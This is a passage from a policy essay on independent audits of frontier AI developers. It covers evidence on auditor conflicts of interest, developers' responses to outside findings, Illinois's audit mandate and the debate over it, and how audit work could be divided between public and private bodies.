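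Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully, and they falsely declared far fewer plants compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution. This last result matters most for deterrence, because it shows that companies changed their behaviour once they expected accurate reports.

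The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. Repeat measurements are easier for smoke than for AI models. A technician can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument, but two competent AI testers can get very different scores from one model because they use different harnesses. An AI regulator copying the Gujarat system would have to keep each auditor's settings and transcripts, and have a second team repeat the tests with both the auditor's harness and its own.

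*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 AI system cards to the people who ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. This funding makes it harder for a reader to rule out leniency, though it doesn't show that any of the results are wrong.

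*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence about the same problem, from a simulated market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, several funders, a regulator and a benchmark owner. The simulation compared an independent benchmark owner with one that sells services to the developers it ranks. These services let developers submit up to ten versions of a model in each round and keep the best score. Developers that paid also got early information about how new benchmarks would award points.

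Language models made the main decisions in only two pairs of runs. In both, the gap between published scores and what customers got widened slightly when the benchmark owner sold these services, by 0.011 and 0.008 on the simulation's own scale. One developer gained seven percentage points of market share in one comparison and nine in the other, while spending a smaller proportion of its budget on safety. Dave and colleagues also ran the simulation 30 times with simple fixed rules instead of language models. The market became more concentrated on average in those runs, but less concentrated in the language-model runs. Neither effect is statistically established.

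Two runs can suggest what to investigate, but they are too few to show how much harm a conflict of interest does. The direction of the result is also unsurprising, because the simulation lets paying developers choose the best of several noisy scores. Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena is stronger evidence that this happens in practice. Neither example involves a hired safety auditor, who would be tempted to overlook a problem rather than to sell extra attempts.

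### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

An accurate audit deters false reports only if developers face consequences when it finds one. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines how companies publicly responded to outside evaluations. Its researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 that identified a credible safety hazard in a particular developer's models, and judged 179 of these to pose a significant risk.

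In 154 of the 179 cases (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and attributed to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Some government policy response followed 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have responded more often than these numbers show. A developer might fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the flaw. The study measures responses the public can verify, which are also the ones other developers see when they consider what could follow from an adverse finding.

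The 14% response rate comes from findings about hazards in models, not false reports, so it isn't an estimate of how often a lie would have consequences. But weak follow-up can still undo a good audit. If the developer in the running example suffered the full loss after only 14% of the audits that exposed its lie, even a perfect audit of every report would fall short of the 25% threshold. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, similar to those in aviation, medicine and finance.

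### Should audits be compulsory?

NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, opposed the Illinois audit requirement in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It objected that the bill required audits by qualified auditors under generally accepted standards, although no such standards had been written and no auditors had been certified, so companies could be fined for failing to do something impossible. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to commission a study of whether enough qualified auditors existed.

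This objection is partly right. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also describe the standards as immature and worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". A certificate based on poor methods could be worse than none, because buyers and regulators might stop asking questions. But the legislature gave developers until 2028, and limited audits are already possible. California's new registry could help companies find suitable auditors, although registration doesn't prove that an auditor can elicit a hidden capability.

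The act that passed omits two other provisions NetChoice criticised, a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a vague definition of harm to children. NetChoice also warned that audits would hurt start-ups, but the act requires them only of developers with revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these developers, a moderate audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue. A high-level audit at $5 million a year would cost 1%, a heavier but still bearable burden.

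Secrecy is a harder problem, because an auditor that learns how a model can help build a weapon, or gets access to the model's weights, becomes another target for thieves. The restrictions that Illinois allows reduce this danger, but an auditor that can't take notes will find it harder to compare a developer's launch post with its safety filing. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms.

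Public inspectors could handle some of the most sensitive work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the potential harm was severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, government bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For certain radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

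Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check governance, security and whatever testers can measure from outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for its share of the work. The comparison shows how governments divide up audits but doesn't establish which division works best. Public inspectors would at least not depend on developers for contracts, though they might still hope to be hired by one.

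Developers accept outside checks more readily when they can decide where to use them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate". This flexibility avoids paying for audits that would reveal nothing new, but it also lets a developer with one false report invite outsiders to examine only its other reports. Self-reporting has the same weakness, because the company that a worrying result would harm decides how hard to look for it.

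Immature methods are a better reason to limit what audits certify than to forgo them. A competent auditor can already re-run a named evaluation, read its logs and report whether the company ran it as described. No auditor can certify that a model has no dangerous capabilities, and a law requiring that would encourage false confidence. Illinois could settle much of this uncertainty before 2028 by requiring auditors to reproduce a random sample of the safety evaluations behind each developer's published results.
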